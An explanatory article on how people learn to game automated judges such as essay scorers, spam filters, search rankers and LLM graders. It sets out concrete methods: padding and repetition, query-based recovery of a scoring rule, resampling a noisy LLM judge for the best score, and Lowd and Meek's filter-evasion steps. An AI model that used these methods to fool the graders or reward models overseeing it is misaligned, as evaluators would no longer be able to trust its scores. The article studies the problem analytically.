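# How people learn to exploit automated judges through repeated feedback

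## What does it mean to game an automated judge?

An automated judge is a program that gives a submission a score, a rank or a pass/fail verdict. Such programs score essays and language tests, filter job applications and rank web pages, and people now also prompt large language models to grade almost any text. Gaming a judge means getting a better verdict on a piece of work without improving it in the way the judge's owner cares about.

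Gaming an automated judge usually takes more than one try. A student uploads a draft to a scoring program and gets 3 out of 6. She adds one sentence, changes nothing else, uploads the essay again and gets a 4. She has learnt that this sentence raised the score of this essay by a point, but not whether it made the essay better. A query is one submission and the response to it. The response is called feedback, and it can be a number, a rank, a verdict or written comments. What she can learn from a query depends on how the program scores her text.

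### How three kinds of judge reach a verdict

The oldest kind of essay scorer counts things. Ellis Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, described a program that his group at the University of Connecticut had been developing since December 1964. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Page's group then wrote routines to measure 30 features of each essay, among them its length, its commas, its spelling errors and how much the length of its words varied. A standard regression program found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' marks. With features x₁ to x₃₀ and weights b₁ to b₃₀, the judge is a single line:

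score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

With every quantity measured in standard deviations, essay length had a weight of 0.32, variation in word length 0.30, and spelling errors −0.13. Changing any feature changes the score by the size of that change times the feature's weight, regardless of what happens to the essay's quality.

Page's program matched the teachers' pooled judgement surprisingly well, with a correlation of 0.71. For 138 essays that had not been used to set the weights, Page printed the correlations among five judges, four of them teachers and one the program, and invited readers to guess which was the computer. The correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.61, and no judge stood out, even though the program largely ignored word order. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) reports that e-rater, the scorer of the American testing organisation ETS, still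 used a form of linear regression, as Page's program had, partly because people can see what each feature contributed.

A search ranker instead puts pages in order. When somebody types search terms, it takes candidate pages from an index built in advance, scores each one on signals such as how well the words match and which other sites link to it, and sorts them by score. A publisher sees a page's position but not its score, and the position can drop because a competitor's page improved, even if the publisher's own page hasn't changed.

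An LLM judge is a large language model given a prompt that contains grading instructions, usually a rubric, and the submission. The model writes a score, a preference between two submissions or a criticism. It has no list of weights for features such as commas, so people mostly find out what changes the score by trying things. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, describe their company's mixed design for scoring short answers about how a student would handle an awkward situation, such as two friends falling out over a group project. Language models first pick out features such as signs of collaboration. A regression based on human ratings then turns those features into a score from 1 to 5.

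### Constructs, proxies and Page's question

The construct is the quality that the owner of the judge wants to measure, such as writing ability or fitness for a job. A proxy feature is something the judge responds to that usually accompanies the construct, but that a person can change without changing the construct. Page made roughly the same distinction, calling an intrinsic quality such as apt word choice a "trin" and a measurable stand-in for it, such as the share of uncommon words, a "prox".

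He settled for proxes because he thought, with some reason, that nobody understood human judgement of essays well enough to program it. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount a 1961 study in which 53 readers from several professions sorted student essays by merit without being given a definition of merit. The readers fell into five groups, which prioritised ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. Modern rubrics grew out of findings like these, so what a writing test is meant to measure is itself partly a compromise between different views of good writing.

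In 1966 Page raised an obvious objection to his own system: "Won't this grading system be easy to con?" A shrewd student might simply supply the proxies it measures. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani answer that students can and do. Their list of known strategies includes repeating paragraphs, swapping in fancier words and reusing words from the question. Developers add filters for strange essays, but they cannot anticipate every trick.

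The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law. In the original wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) reproduce in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the pattern can be real and still depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected. Varied word length went with good marks in Page's sample, but presumably few of those pupils were choosing long words to get a better mark from a computer. If pupils have a reason to do so, the correlation may not survive. Educational testing had its own version of the law by 1951, when E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised tests, warned that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real goal of teaching. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement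 to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes the warning and reviews evidence that the resulting score inflation is common and often very large.

### Three edits to one essay

Suppose the student's essay answers a task from eRevise, a system that researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of Pittsburgh built for students in grades five to seven. Students read an article, for instance on whether space exploration deserves funding, and argue whether its author convinced them. They then get feedback, such as to use more evidence, and revise their essays. *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* (Wang, Matsumura and colleagues, 2022) reports that the score depends on four features: how many pieces of evidence the student uses, how specific they are, whether the student explains or just lists them, and word count.

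She could add a relevant fact from the article and explain what it proves, insert stock linking phrases such as "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis", or repeat her second paragraph word for word. Each edit makes the essay longer, so any formula that gives length a positive weight adds points for the added length.

Adding the evidence is honest improvement, since the task is about using evidence. Pasting the paragraph twice is gaming, if it works. The linking phrases could be either. "On the other hand" helps a reader when two paragraphs really do contrast, but it helps only the student when the remarks it links are unconnected.

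In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) make the same distinction for all sorts of judges. A person games an algorithm by deliberately changing its estimate without changing the characteristic that it estimates. Their example is a health score that uses data from a fitness tracker. Someone can raise the score by taking up exercise, which also makes him healthier, but he games it if he straps the tracker to his dog and watches television.

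Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make this precise. A person with features x, facing a judge f, picks the change a that gives the largest value of f(x + a) − c(a; x), the verdict minus the cost of the change. Call the true quality Y. The improvement that the judge encourages is then

I(f) = (average Y after people respond to f) − (average Y before)

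If I(f) is above zero, the judge encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. The hard part is finding out what causes what. Suppose an employer's filter favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who respond by contributing more are improving if contributing makes people more skilled, but gaming if skilled people merely happen to contribute more. The filter and the applicants' behaviour are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whether contributing builds skill.

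Miller and colleagues show that a judge measuring only a proxy can even encourage real work, when changing the proxy together with the quality it stands for takes less effort than changing the proxy alone. For example, a pupil graded by a program that only counts words will improve if they find it easier to fill a page with facts than with waffle.

Whether an edit counts as honest or as manipulation can also depend on the judge, as it does in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), which models manipulation and improvement side by side. Repeating text, for example, has raised scores from one judge and lowered them from another. Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier scorer, built on the same type of neural network as language models, for which duplicating a response added an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. When they duplicated 545 answers for their own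 scorer, the average fell from 3.11 to 2.82. Adding a stock sentence promising to behave in a respectful and non-judgmental manner raised the average to 3.28, a very small effect given how widely the scores spread. This was a company testing its own product, so it is limited evidence about other LLM judges.

Cheating means breaking the rules, whether or not the score tracks the construct. A pupil who hands in her sister's essay has cheated even if the essay is excellent, but one who pastes her own paragraph in twice probably hasn't. Koretz distinguishes cheating from coaching, his term for preparation aimed at incidental details of a test. For example, no rule forbids pupils from memorising the most common whole-number triangles, such as 3:4:5, which lets them answer many questions on Pythagoras' theorem without understanding it.

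The sister's essay also shows why the choice of construct matters. It deserves its high score as a text, but it is worthless as evidence of the pupil's ability. The honest edit has a milder form of this problem, because a pupil who adds evidence after a program tells her to has a better essay but may not have become a better writer. In language testing the construct is the person's ability, so *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of gaming as the use of strategies, including memorised templates, that "misrepresent or obscure a test taker's true ability".

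Whether gaming is wrong is a separate question. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally, and suspect that people call gaming cheating when the poor do it and shrewdness when the rich do. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, go further and question the test itself. In their example, a capable law graduate from a modest background takes golf lessons because elite firms hire people who seem to fit in. She is gaming the firm's test, but the firm is using golf as a stand-in for social class, which has nothing to do with legal skill, so it is hard to see her as the one at fault.

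### What the score leaves open

A teacher who sees only that an essay went from 3 to 4 cannot tell which of the three edits the student made. The judge adds its features into one score, so a point gained by padding looks the same as a point gained by evidence. Real improvement can also barely change the score. In one study of eRevise that Wang and colleagues summarise, the average overall score for evidence rose only from 2.62 to 2.72 on a four-point scale, which could easily be chance, although pupils had clearly added more evidence and more specific evidence. About a fifth of them already had full marks on the first draft, so their scores could not rise.

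Blind human scoring helps distinguish gaming from real improvement. A trained reader scores each essay without seeing the machine's score or knowing which version was revised. This reader will notice a repeated paragraph. If the machine's scores rise over many essays while the blind scores stay flat, gaming is the most likely explanation.

When automated scores and human marks both go up, this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because human markers also reward surface features. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 English essays by pupils in Germany and Switzerland, all marked by experienced ETS raters. After allowing for the pupils' English proficiency and background, length explained a further 24% of the variation in marks. Some of that may be legitimate, since developing an argument takes space and the proficiency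 measure was incomplete.

Fleckenstein and colleagues then gave 84 trainee teachers essays of different lengths that the experts had scored equally. The trainees rated the short essays higher, at an average of 3.11 against 2.70 for the long ones, and the gap was widest among weak essays. Either the trainees undervalue length or the experts overvalue it. The researchers favour the first explanation because they think novices are unlikely to be less biased than trained raters, but this is more an assumption about expertise than a finding.

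Spelling has a similar influence on marks. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which teachers gave lower content marks to essays with more language errors, in one case after being told explicitly to grade only content. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three raters mark six student essays and 24 by language models on a 100-point Korean rubric. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and spelling conventions and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of that difference. The sample is tiny, and spelling was a legitimate part of the rubric, but a student could have gained some of those points from human raters just by running a spelling checker.

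Automated scorers can also reproduce human habits, because developers build them to match human marks. In one earlier analysis that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, a model using only word count and its square accounted for 53% of the variation in human ratings. This is why Wang and colleagues do not accept agreement with human raters as proof that a program measures the right thing. They also checked eRevise scores against reading achievement and how much practice a class had had in this kind of writing, and found that the scores correlated with both.

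### Three ways to learn a judge's weaknesses

People can learn what a judge rewards through their own queries, as the student with the extra sentence did. This works better on a program than on a person. Human judges differ from one another and from day to day, as Bambauer and Zarsky point out, while a program applies the same model to everyone at any given time. What someone learns from one query therefore still applies to later ones unless somebody has changed the program.

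It also holds for other people, so they can pool what they know. Samant and colleagues, most of them at the testing company Pearson, describe forums, social media influencers and preparation firms that promote ready-made material for its English test. A candidate can use the results of many other people's attempts without making any of their own. Bambauer and Zarsky think people with money and education have the advantage, because gaming takes information, time and effort.

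The owner may also publish the criteria, and what people learn then depends on what is published. The public rubric for one essay task in the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, asks for effective vocabulary and compelling reasons. It describes the construct but not the proxies, so a reader learns what good work looks like but not that a program might judge vocabulary by how rare the words are. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that people can game a decision-making algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. That seems right where the only practical way to meet a criterion is to do the work, but it is less reassuring for a criterion like word count, which anyone can meet by pasting a paragraph in twice.

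## How much can a person learn from a series of scores?

Someone who cannot see a judge's rule can try to work it out from the scores. An invented essay scorer makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

score = 1 + 0.005 × words + 0.3 × linking phrases − 0.1 × errors

A draft with 300 words, two linking phrases and four errors gets 1 + 1.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.7.

### Four exact scores reveal the whole rule

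Suppose a student knows that the program counts words, linking phrases and errors, but doesn't know how much weight it gives each. She uploads her draft and then three more versions that each differ from it in one way.

| Version | Exact score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2.7 | 3 |
| 100 more words | 3.2 | 3 |
| One more linking phrase | 3.0 | 3 |
| One error fewer | 2.8 | 3 |

If the writer sees exact scores, she can tell that adding 100 words raised her score by 0.5 points, or 0.005 per word. Adding a linking phrase raises it by 0.3, and correcting an error raises it by 0.1. She then subtracts the contributions of the draft's words, linking phrases and errors from its score, which leaves a constant of 1. She can use these values to predict the score of any essay without uploading it.

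The rule has four unknown numbers, so she needs four equations. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) shows that recovering a linear rule with d features takes d + 1 queries, provided that the outputs are exact and no query is redundant. In its tests, software copied simple two-way classifiers perfectly with an average of 41 queries, and copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown numbers almost perfectly with 11,125. The language models behind LLM judges typically have billions of such numbers, so nobody could reconstruct one from a few dozen marks.

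### Rounding hides small changes

Essay scorers often round to whole points, in which case all four versions get a 3. The student's draft has an unrounded score of 2.7 and needs 3.5 to be rounded up to 4. Adding 160 words or three linking phrases would be enough, but correcting all four errors would raise the score only to 3.1, which is still reported as a 3. Because she sees the same score each time, she might conclude that none of her changes matters.

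The lower boundary, at 2.5, is much closer. If she takes out one linking phrase, the essay drops to 2.4 and the program returns a 2. She would therefore learn more by making her draft worse than by improving it, but few people who want a better mark are likely to try that. Some evidence for this comes from a different task. Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019), in *Testing one or multiple*, asked people to find out which switches turned on a fan. Some participants preferred tests they expected to turn the fan on, even when a test they expected to fail would have taught them just as much.

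A patient student can still recover the rule from whole points. She finds that a 500-word version gets a 4, then keeps halving the gap between 300 and 500 words. After eight more uploads, she knows that the score rises from 3 to 4 at exactly 460 words. At 459 words, almost any small improvement will raise the score to 4. If she adds a linking phrase, the threshold drops to 400 words, so a phrase is worth 60 words. If she corrects an error instead, it drops to 440, so an error lowers the score as much as 20 extra words raise it. Rounding slows the search but doesn't prevent it, so some safeguards withhold more information. For example, the Ladder mechanism reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

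### How much information ten scores can carry

Information theory limits how much any strategy can learn from scores. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A score from 1 to 6 carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. Ten scores carry at most 25.8 bits, because there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences.

If each of the four numbers in the invented rule could take any of 100 values, there would be 100 million possible rules. Ten whole-point scores could not reliably single out the right one, however cleverly the student chose her drafts.

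In practice she will learn much less than 25.8 bits. A score carries the full 2.58 bits only if all six values were equally likely beforehand, and she wouldn't expect an essay that just got a 3 to get a 6 after one added sentence. If she is 90% sure of another 3 and gives a 4 the remaining 10%, the next score will carry only 0.47 bits on average. Part of that information may reflect chance or some peculiarity of this essay rather than the rule. She may also draw the wrong conclusion from the score, which the limit doesn't account for.

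How much she learns depends on which version she tries next. Coenen and colleagues measure the value of a test by its expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after seeing the result

Bits here measure uncertainty about which of the remaining possible rules is the true one. One of their examples is a fuse box with 20 unlabelled switches, one of which controls the bedroom light. Trying a single switch gives 0.29 bits of information on average, while turning on ten at once gives a full bit, because it rules out half the switches whether or not the light comes on. But if many of the switches work the light, turning on ten will almost always light the room, and a person will learn almost nothing. Trying them one by one is better in that case.

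In four experiments, Coenen and colleagues found that people tested one switch at a time when they expected many causes, and were more likely to test several together when they expected few. They still tested single switches too often, and some repeated tests whose outcome they should already have known.

It therefore makes sense for the student to change several things at once if she suspects that only one of them counts. With a scorer that responds to every feature, like the invented one, she does better to change one at a time.

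### Getting a higher score without learning anything

So far, the same essay has always received the same score. That holds for a fixed formula, but an LLM judge can give one text different scores on different occasions. Suppose the score of an unchanged essay varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A student uploads the essay ten times and keeps the best result. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

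1.54 × 0.4 ≈ 0.62 points

She has gained more than half a point without changing the essay. Two tries would gain her 0.23 points on average, and a hundred tries about 1.00, so most of the benefit comes early. If she then had to submit the essay once more for the mark that counts, her expected score would be the mean again.

Scientists have the same problem when they run many analyses and report the most striking one. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows that the resulting bias is limited by how much information about the noise goes into the choice. A student who decides in advance that her third upload will count doesn't benefit from luck on average, because her choice doesn't depend on the scores.

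Noise also makes it harder to learn what works. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.57. A linking phrase that raises the score by 0.3 points on average would appear to lower it about 30% of the time. She would have to upload each version 32 times to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 0.1. Someone who uploads each version once can easily form a superstition, because the edit made just before a lucky score seems to have caused it.

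### Finding a cheap way past a filter

A spammer doesn't need to know an email filter's weights if he can find one message that gets through and still sells his product. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries it takes to find such a message.

In their main model, the filter adds up weighted features, as Page's essay scorer did, and rejects any message whose total exceeds a threshold. The spammer sees only whether a message got through. He starts from an ideal sales pitch and pays for each departure from it:

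cost = a₁ × |change in feature 1| + … + aₙ × |change in feature n|

Each aᵢ measures how much changing that feature by one unit harms him. Removing the product's name, for instance, would probably harm him more than removing most other words. He wants a message that the filter accepts and whose changes do him the least total harm, or close to the least.

When features can take any numerical value, the method resembles the student's trick with the 459-word essay:

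1. Take one rejected message and one accepted message. Change the features of the rejected one to match the accepted one, one at a time, until the verdict flips.
2. Adjust the feature that flipped it until the message sits right at the tipping point.
3. For every other feature, find how far it has to move to flip the verdict. These distances reveal the relative weights.
4. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

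Lowd and Meek prove that this gets within any chosen margin of the lowest possible cost. The number of queries is polynomial, so it grows manageably as features are added rather than, for example, doubling with each one.

The last step matters most for gaming, because the fastest solution changes a single feature. Suppose the student needs ten seconds to insert a linking phrase, three to add a word and thirty to find and correct an error. Phrases then earn her 0.03 points per second, words 0.0017 and corrections 0.0033. Her fastest option is to insert three phrases and change nothing else, which raises the draft from 2.7 to 3.6 and earns a 4. A judge with a linear rule thus rewards people for pushing one feature to excess, until a cap or a human reader stops them.

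The problem is harder when each feature is simply present or absent, like a word in an email. Lowd and Meek show that even finding out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The spammer can still do well if all changes to his ideal text are equally bad for him. He starts from a message that gets through and undoes any change he doesn't need to get past the filter. He also looks for single changes that can replace two others, and stops when neither step works. The resulting message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

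Lowd and Meek tested this method in a simulation, with software acting as the spammer. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each one 1,000 times with each of three word lists. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than the smallest one that would have worked. Depending on the filter and the list, the median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, and the median number of queries needed to find one was between 9,000 and 261,000. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the software never found a word that flipped the verdict.

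Students won't upload an essay 9,000 times, but Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they note that someone who knows the domain could manage with far fewer queries. A numerical score also carries more information than a yes-or-no answer.

Other assumptions of the model favor the spammer. He knows which features the filter uses and can combine them freely, and the filter never changes and always gives the same message the same verdict. An essay writer can rarely change one feature alone, because adding a fact also adds words. Lowd and Meek left noisy and frequently retrained filters as open questions. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended their result beyond linear rules, to filters for which either the accepted or the rejected messages form a region without dents or holes. The attacker can evade these filters too without reconstructing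 the rule.

### What people manage with real feedback

Research on strategic classification, the study of judging people who adapt to the judge, usually assumes that people know the judge's rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) questions this assumption, but also quotes a warning from the paper that introduced the framework that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its verdicts. Experiments suggest that ordinary people slowly learn parts of such a rule.

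*Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) is the closest human counterpart to Lowd and Meek's simulation. The researchers recruited 265 people online to disguise spam and phishing emails. Participants had 20 submissions per email and learnt immediately whether each one had got through. If it had, they also saw a score, which was higher the closer their version was to the original. They earned between $1 and $5 depending on their best score, and nobody told them how the filter or the scoring worked.

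The filter stopped 77% of participants' submissions, though that share fell with practice. The scores of the emails that got through showed little sign of improving. Participants were apparently learning to get past the filter, but not to do it with as few changes as possible, which was the aim of Lowd and Meek's method.

One likely reason is that they changed too much at once. They made almost 48 edits per submission on average, so they could learn very little from a single verdict about which edits mattered. They also spent less time on their next attempt after failing to improve than after improving, although a run of failures is arguably when it would help to stop and think. These were crowd workers with about an hour of practice at most, and professional spammers are presumably better at it.

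In some of the tasks, Ke and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random. The share of rejected submissions rose to 82%, which probably understates the damage. If participants had written equally good emails, the share would have fallen to about 72%, because the reversals would have turned more rejections into acceptances than the other way round. (This assumes that the 82% counts the verdicts as participants saw them.) Each false verdict also multiplied the odds of rejection on later tries by about 1.5. Most false verdicts were probably acceptances, so people may have kept building on emails that the filter would normally have rejected.

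Even a lot of feedback may not teach people to predict a judge's verdicts. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), people edited hotel reviews while a program showed, in real time, how confident it was that each review was fake or genuine. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the program's response to about 225 texts. Those given no other help then predicted the verdict on a new review correctly only 53% of the time when the judge was a simple linear model and 57% when it was BERT, a neural language model. Random guessing would give about 50%. They managed to flip the verdict on just 15% and 12% of the test reviews, respectively.

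During practice, another group saw highlights in the text and the 20 words most closely associated with each of BERT's verdicts. In the test, without that help, they flipped the verdict on 32% of the reviews but were no better than the others at predicting verdicts. People can evidently learn a few useful tricks without understanding the judge as a whole, and that may be enough to game it.

Fake reviews are unusually hard for people because they have little idea what marks a review as fake. People do much better when they can guess which words matter. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 people to fool a program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Participants could only replace single words and had to keep the review's meaning. They changed the program's classification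 of 49% of the reviews. Successful attempts that kept the meaning took 10.9 queries on average, while the averages for four algorithms ranged from 293 to about 141,000.

The comparison favors the human participants because they also saw highlights showing which words the program relied on, and the researchers did not count the queries needed to produce those highlights. When other people read the successful edits, they judged that only 58% still expressed the original opinion. Many participants had changed the program's verdict by making the review more positive or more negative, so the new verdict was arguably correct. An essay writer has the opposite problem for the same reason, since someone who watches only the score can easily lose track of what the text says.

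Some rules are harder to infer than others, even with plenty of feedback. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three experiments in which people predicted an outcome from several cues. Feedback helped when it let them work out whether the outcome rose or fell with each cue. Participants then seem to have added the cues, even though the true rule was not additive.

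That habit suits a scorer like Page's, but it fails when features matter only in combination. *People fail to learn probabilistic XOR rules even in a small feature space* tested such a rule in a game where people predicted whether an opponent would choose heads or tails. People failed to learn the rule even though only two yes/no features mattered, each useless on its own. If linking phrases raised the scores of long essays and lowered those of short ones, a student would probably conclude that linking phrases have little effect.

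People can also misuse a rule that they know. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 people a bar chart of the true weights that an imaginary college admissions program gave to features such as the interview and the résumé. Participants had to divide ten hours of preparation between the features, with diminishing returns on each. With two features of unequal weight, 5 of 24 people found the best division. With four unequal features, only 1 of 24 did, and on average people spent about four hours too few on the most important feature. Eighteen of those 24 spent time on the least important feature, though the best division gave it none.

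Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of this to people misjudging the weights, just as people often misjudge probabilities. They acknowledge that people may instead be reluctant to leave any feature untouched. Poor arithmetic could also explain it, in a survey that took five and a half minutes. Under any of these explanations, a student who had worked out the invented rule exactly might still spend her evening correcting errors worth a tenth of a point each.

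## How well have experts done when asked to fool essay scorers?

The people who disguised emails and edited hotel reviews got a lot of feedback, but most of them had little idea how the judge worked. Experts who set out to fool essay scorers have mostly instead found out what the program measures, then written something to exploit it. They have usually succeeded, but it is much less clear that a student sitting an exam could do the same.

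### Twenty-seven writers against e-rater

ETS invited people to try to fool its essay scorer, e-rater, several years before using it on the GRE. Powers, Burstein and colleagues ran the study, *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). According to NCTE, the American association of English teachers, they approached writing specialists, linguists and experts in language testing and software. Twenty-seven people, including linguistics professors, students and some of ETS's own assessment specialists, wrote at least one essay each.

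The researchers gave the writers a description of e-rater's general approach, its techniques and the specific cue words it searched for. Each writer received two GRE essay questions and was asked to write two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one it would score too low. They also had to explain why they expected each trick to work. Two trained readers then scored the essays from 1 to 6 by the usual GRE criteria. The readers knew what the study was about but not which way a writer was trying to push the score, so their scoring was nearly blind.

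The writers submitted 63 essays. The two readers were within one point of each other on 92% of them, while e-rater was within one point of the readers on only about 65%. The correlation between the two readers' scores was 0.82, but between e-rater's scores and either reader's it was only about 0.4. By contrast, in an earlier study that ETS summarises, e-rater was within one point of the human raters 93% of the time on essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who weren't trying to fool it.

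Writers were much better at pushing scores up than down. They expected 30 essays to score too high, and 26 did. They expected 24 to score too low, and only 10 did. (They made no prediction for the other nine.)

The count of 26 successes slightly overstates how well the experts did. In six of them, e-rater's score was only half a point above the human score, which can happen whenever the two readers differ by a point and e-rater matches the higher one. The gap was at least a point in 20 of the 30 essays, and two points or more in eight. E-rater at that time also gave fewer very high and very low scores than people did, so a deliberately terrible essay would tend to score above its human mark even without a trick. Some of the 26 may have succeeded for this reason.

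The biggest gaps came from repetition. Some writers pasted in the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but reworded its first sentence, swapped a few key words and reordered the other sentences. Rambling essays with faulty logic also did well if they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

In its summary of the procedure, ETS doesn't mention the writers receiving scores between essays. If they received none, the study measured how well people can exploit a judge using a description of it, and doesn't show how much they would have learnt from queries. Writers who saw e-rater's scores could have dropped the tricks that failed and pushed the others further, so 26 out of 30 may understate how well the same people could have done with feedback.

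Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if used alone in a high-stakes test. ETS later added flags that send essays with repeated paragraphs to a human rater.

### What the Intelligent Essay Assessor missed

Tim McGee, who ran a college writing programme, did see scores. *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor* describes his three trials from 2001 on a scorer that its makers advertised as understanding the meaning of essays. The scorer used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that estimates what a text is about from its words, without analysing its grammar. The company's website let visitors edit sample essays and submit them for a new score.

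McGee started with a biology essay that traced the path of blood through the heart and had scored 4 out of 5. He reversed the order of its 13 sentences. Every score stayed the same, including those for content and style.

Next he took a history essay on the Great Depression that had received the top score of 5 and reversed its facts throughout. "Was" became "was not", "biggest" became "smallest", and Roosevelt went from a moderate to a radical. Again, no score changed.

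McGee then took a psychology answer about a stroke patient, kept most of its vocabulary and turned the rest into nonsense. The writer now proposes to "fasten his angular gyrus to his occipital lobe". The content score dropped from 7 to 6 out of 10, but the mechanics score rose from 6 to 7, and the overall score stayed at 7. When McGee submitted the same three texts four years later, after the educational publisher Pearson had bought the company, they got the same scores.

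McGee did query the program, but to find out what it measured rather than to raise a score, and none of his edits raised an overall score. He found several kinds of error that a student could apparently make without losing points. A student who had memorised the vocabulary of the circulatory system but didn't know which way blood flows might score as well as one who understood it. McGee tested each change on only one essay, and whole-point scores can hide a small drop, but reversing the facts in all 24 sentences of a history essay should lower the score enough to show.

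According to McGee, ETS staff objected that a fair test of a scorer should use essays that real students might submit in good faith. The stroke essay fails that standard. The history essay comes closer to meeting it, because students do get facts backwards, though they rarely reverse every fact in an essay.

### BABEL and the argument with ETS

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went further by using meaningless essays. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a program that he and three undergraduates wrote in 2014 to turn one to three keywords into an essay full of long, rare words. They wrote it over four weekly meetings and based the design largely on a published description of the features that e-rater measures. The essays got high scores from e-rater and the three other scorers they could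 access.

BABEL normally produced about 500 words. Because e-rater accepted up to 1,000 and gave credit for length, Perelman often generated two essays from the same keywords and interleaved their paragraphs. He then submitted 19 pairs of essays to a practice site where anyone can pay for an e-rater score. ETS's *ScoreItNow! Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE General Test* lists a price of $20 for two essays, so his 38 scores would cost $380.

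Sixteen of the 38 essays got a 6, the highest possible score, and even the lowest-scoring pair got two 4s. One top-scoring essay contains the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. This suggests that length mattered, but showing how much would require the lengths of the other 22.

ETS responded by building a detector, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version gave many more 3s on three of the five exam tasks, but they acknowledge that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

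Their explanation applies to any scorer that adds up weighted features. Such a formula counts each feature's value without checking whether it is normal. BABEL essays used such rare words that their measured vocabulary sophistication did not overlap with that of genuine essays with similar scores. A human reader would take this as a sign that something was wrong, but the formula added points for it.

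The same oddity made the essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, and it correctly sorted all 41,260 test essays into BABEL and genuine. They then checked for false alarms by running it on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had already given all but one of those a 1, a 0 or no score. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence about milder cases, though, and Cahill and colleagues note that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify.

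They also argue that no student is likely to produce BABEL's kind of text in an exam, even from memory. Perelman agrees, and for that reason calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem". He meant BABEL as an extreme demonstration of what e-rater rewards. He thinks the real danger is that coaching firms know the same weaknesses and teach students to pad their essays and memorise long, rare words, which a BABEL detector almost certainly won't catch. At least one coach, TOEFL Resources, describes in *a few more e rater notes* giving students sentences to memorise that are meant to raise their e-rater scores.

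Perelman is probably right that the detector would miss these students, but they may not gain much. BABEL uses every trick at once, to an absurd degree. In a 2014 simulation that Cahill and colleagues summarise, ETS researchers had software replace up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate with a memorised list might. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman fairly objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A well-coached student's essay would fall somewhere between one with ten substituted words and a thousand words of gibberish, a range that neither experiment covers.

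ETS's other defence is the human reader. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, concede that clever nonsense can fool an automated scorer, but argue that a person who also reads the essay would detect it. How much this helps depends on how ETS combines the two scores. In the arrangement they recommended, which ETS later adopted for the GRE, e-rater only checked the human score. If the two disagreed, a second person read the essay. The final score always came from people, so a candidate who fooled only e-rater would gain nothing.

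By 2020, however, ETS's website, which Perelman quotes, said that ETS averaged the human and machine scores if they closely agreed. Under that rule, a candidate who fools only e-rater can gain at most half the largest gap ETS allows before it adds a second reader. So the GRE was never as easy to game as the practice site, where e-rater scores alone. Perelman's worry is more serious for tests that drop the human reader to save money.

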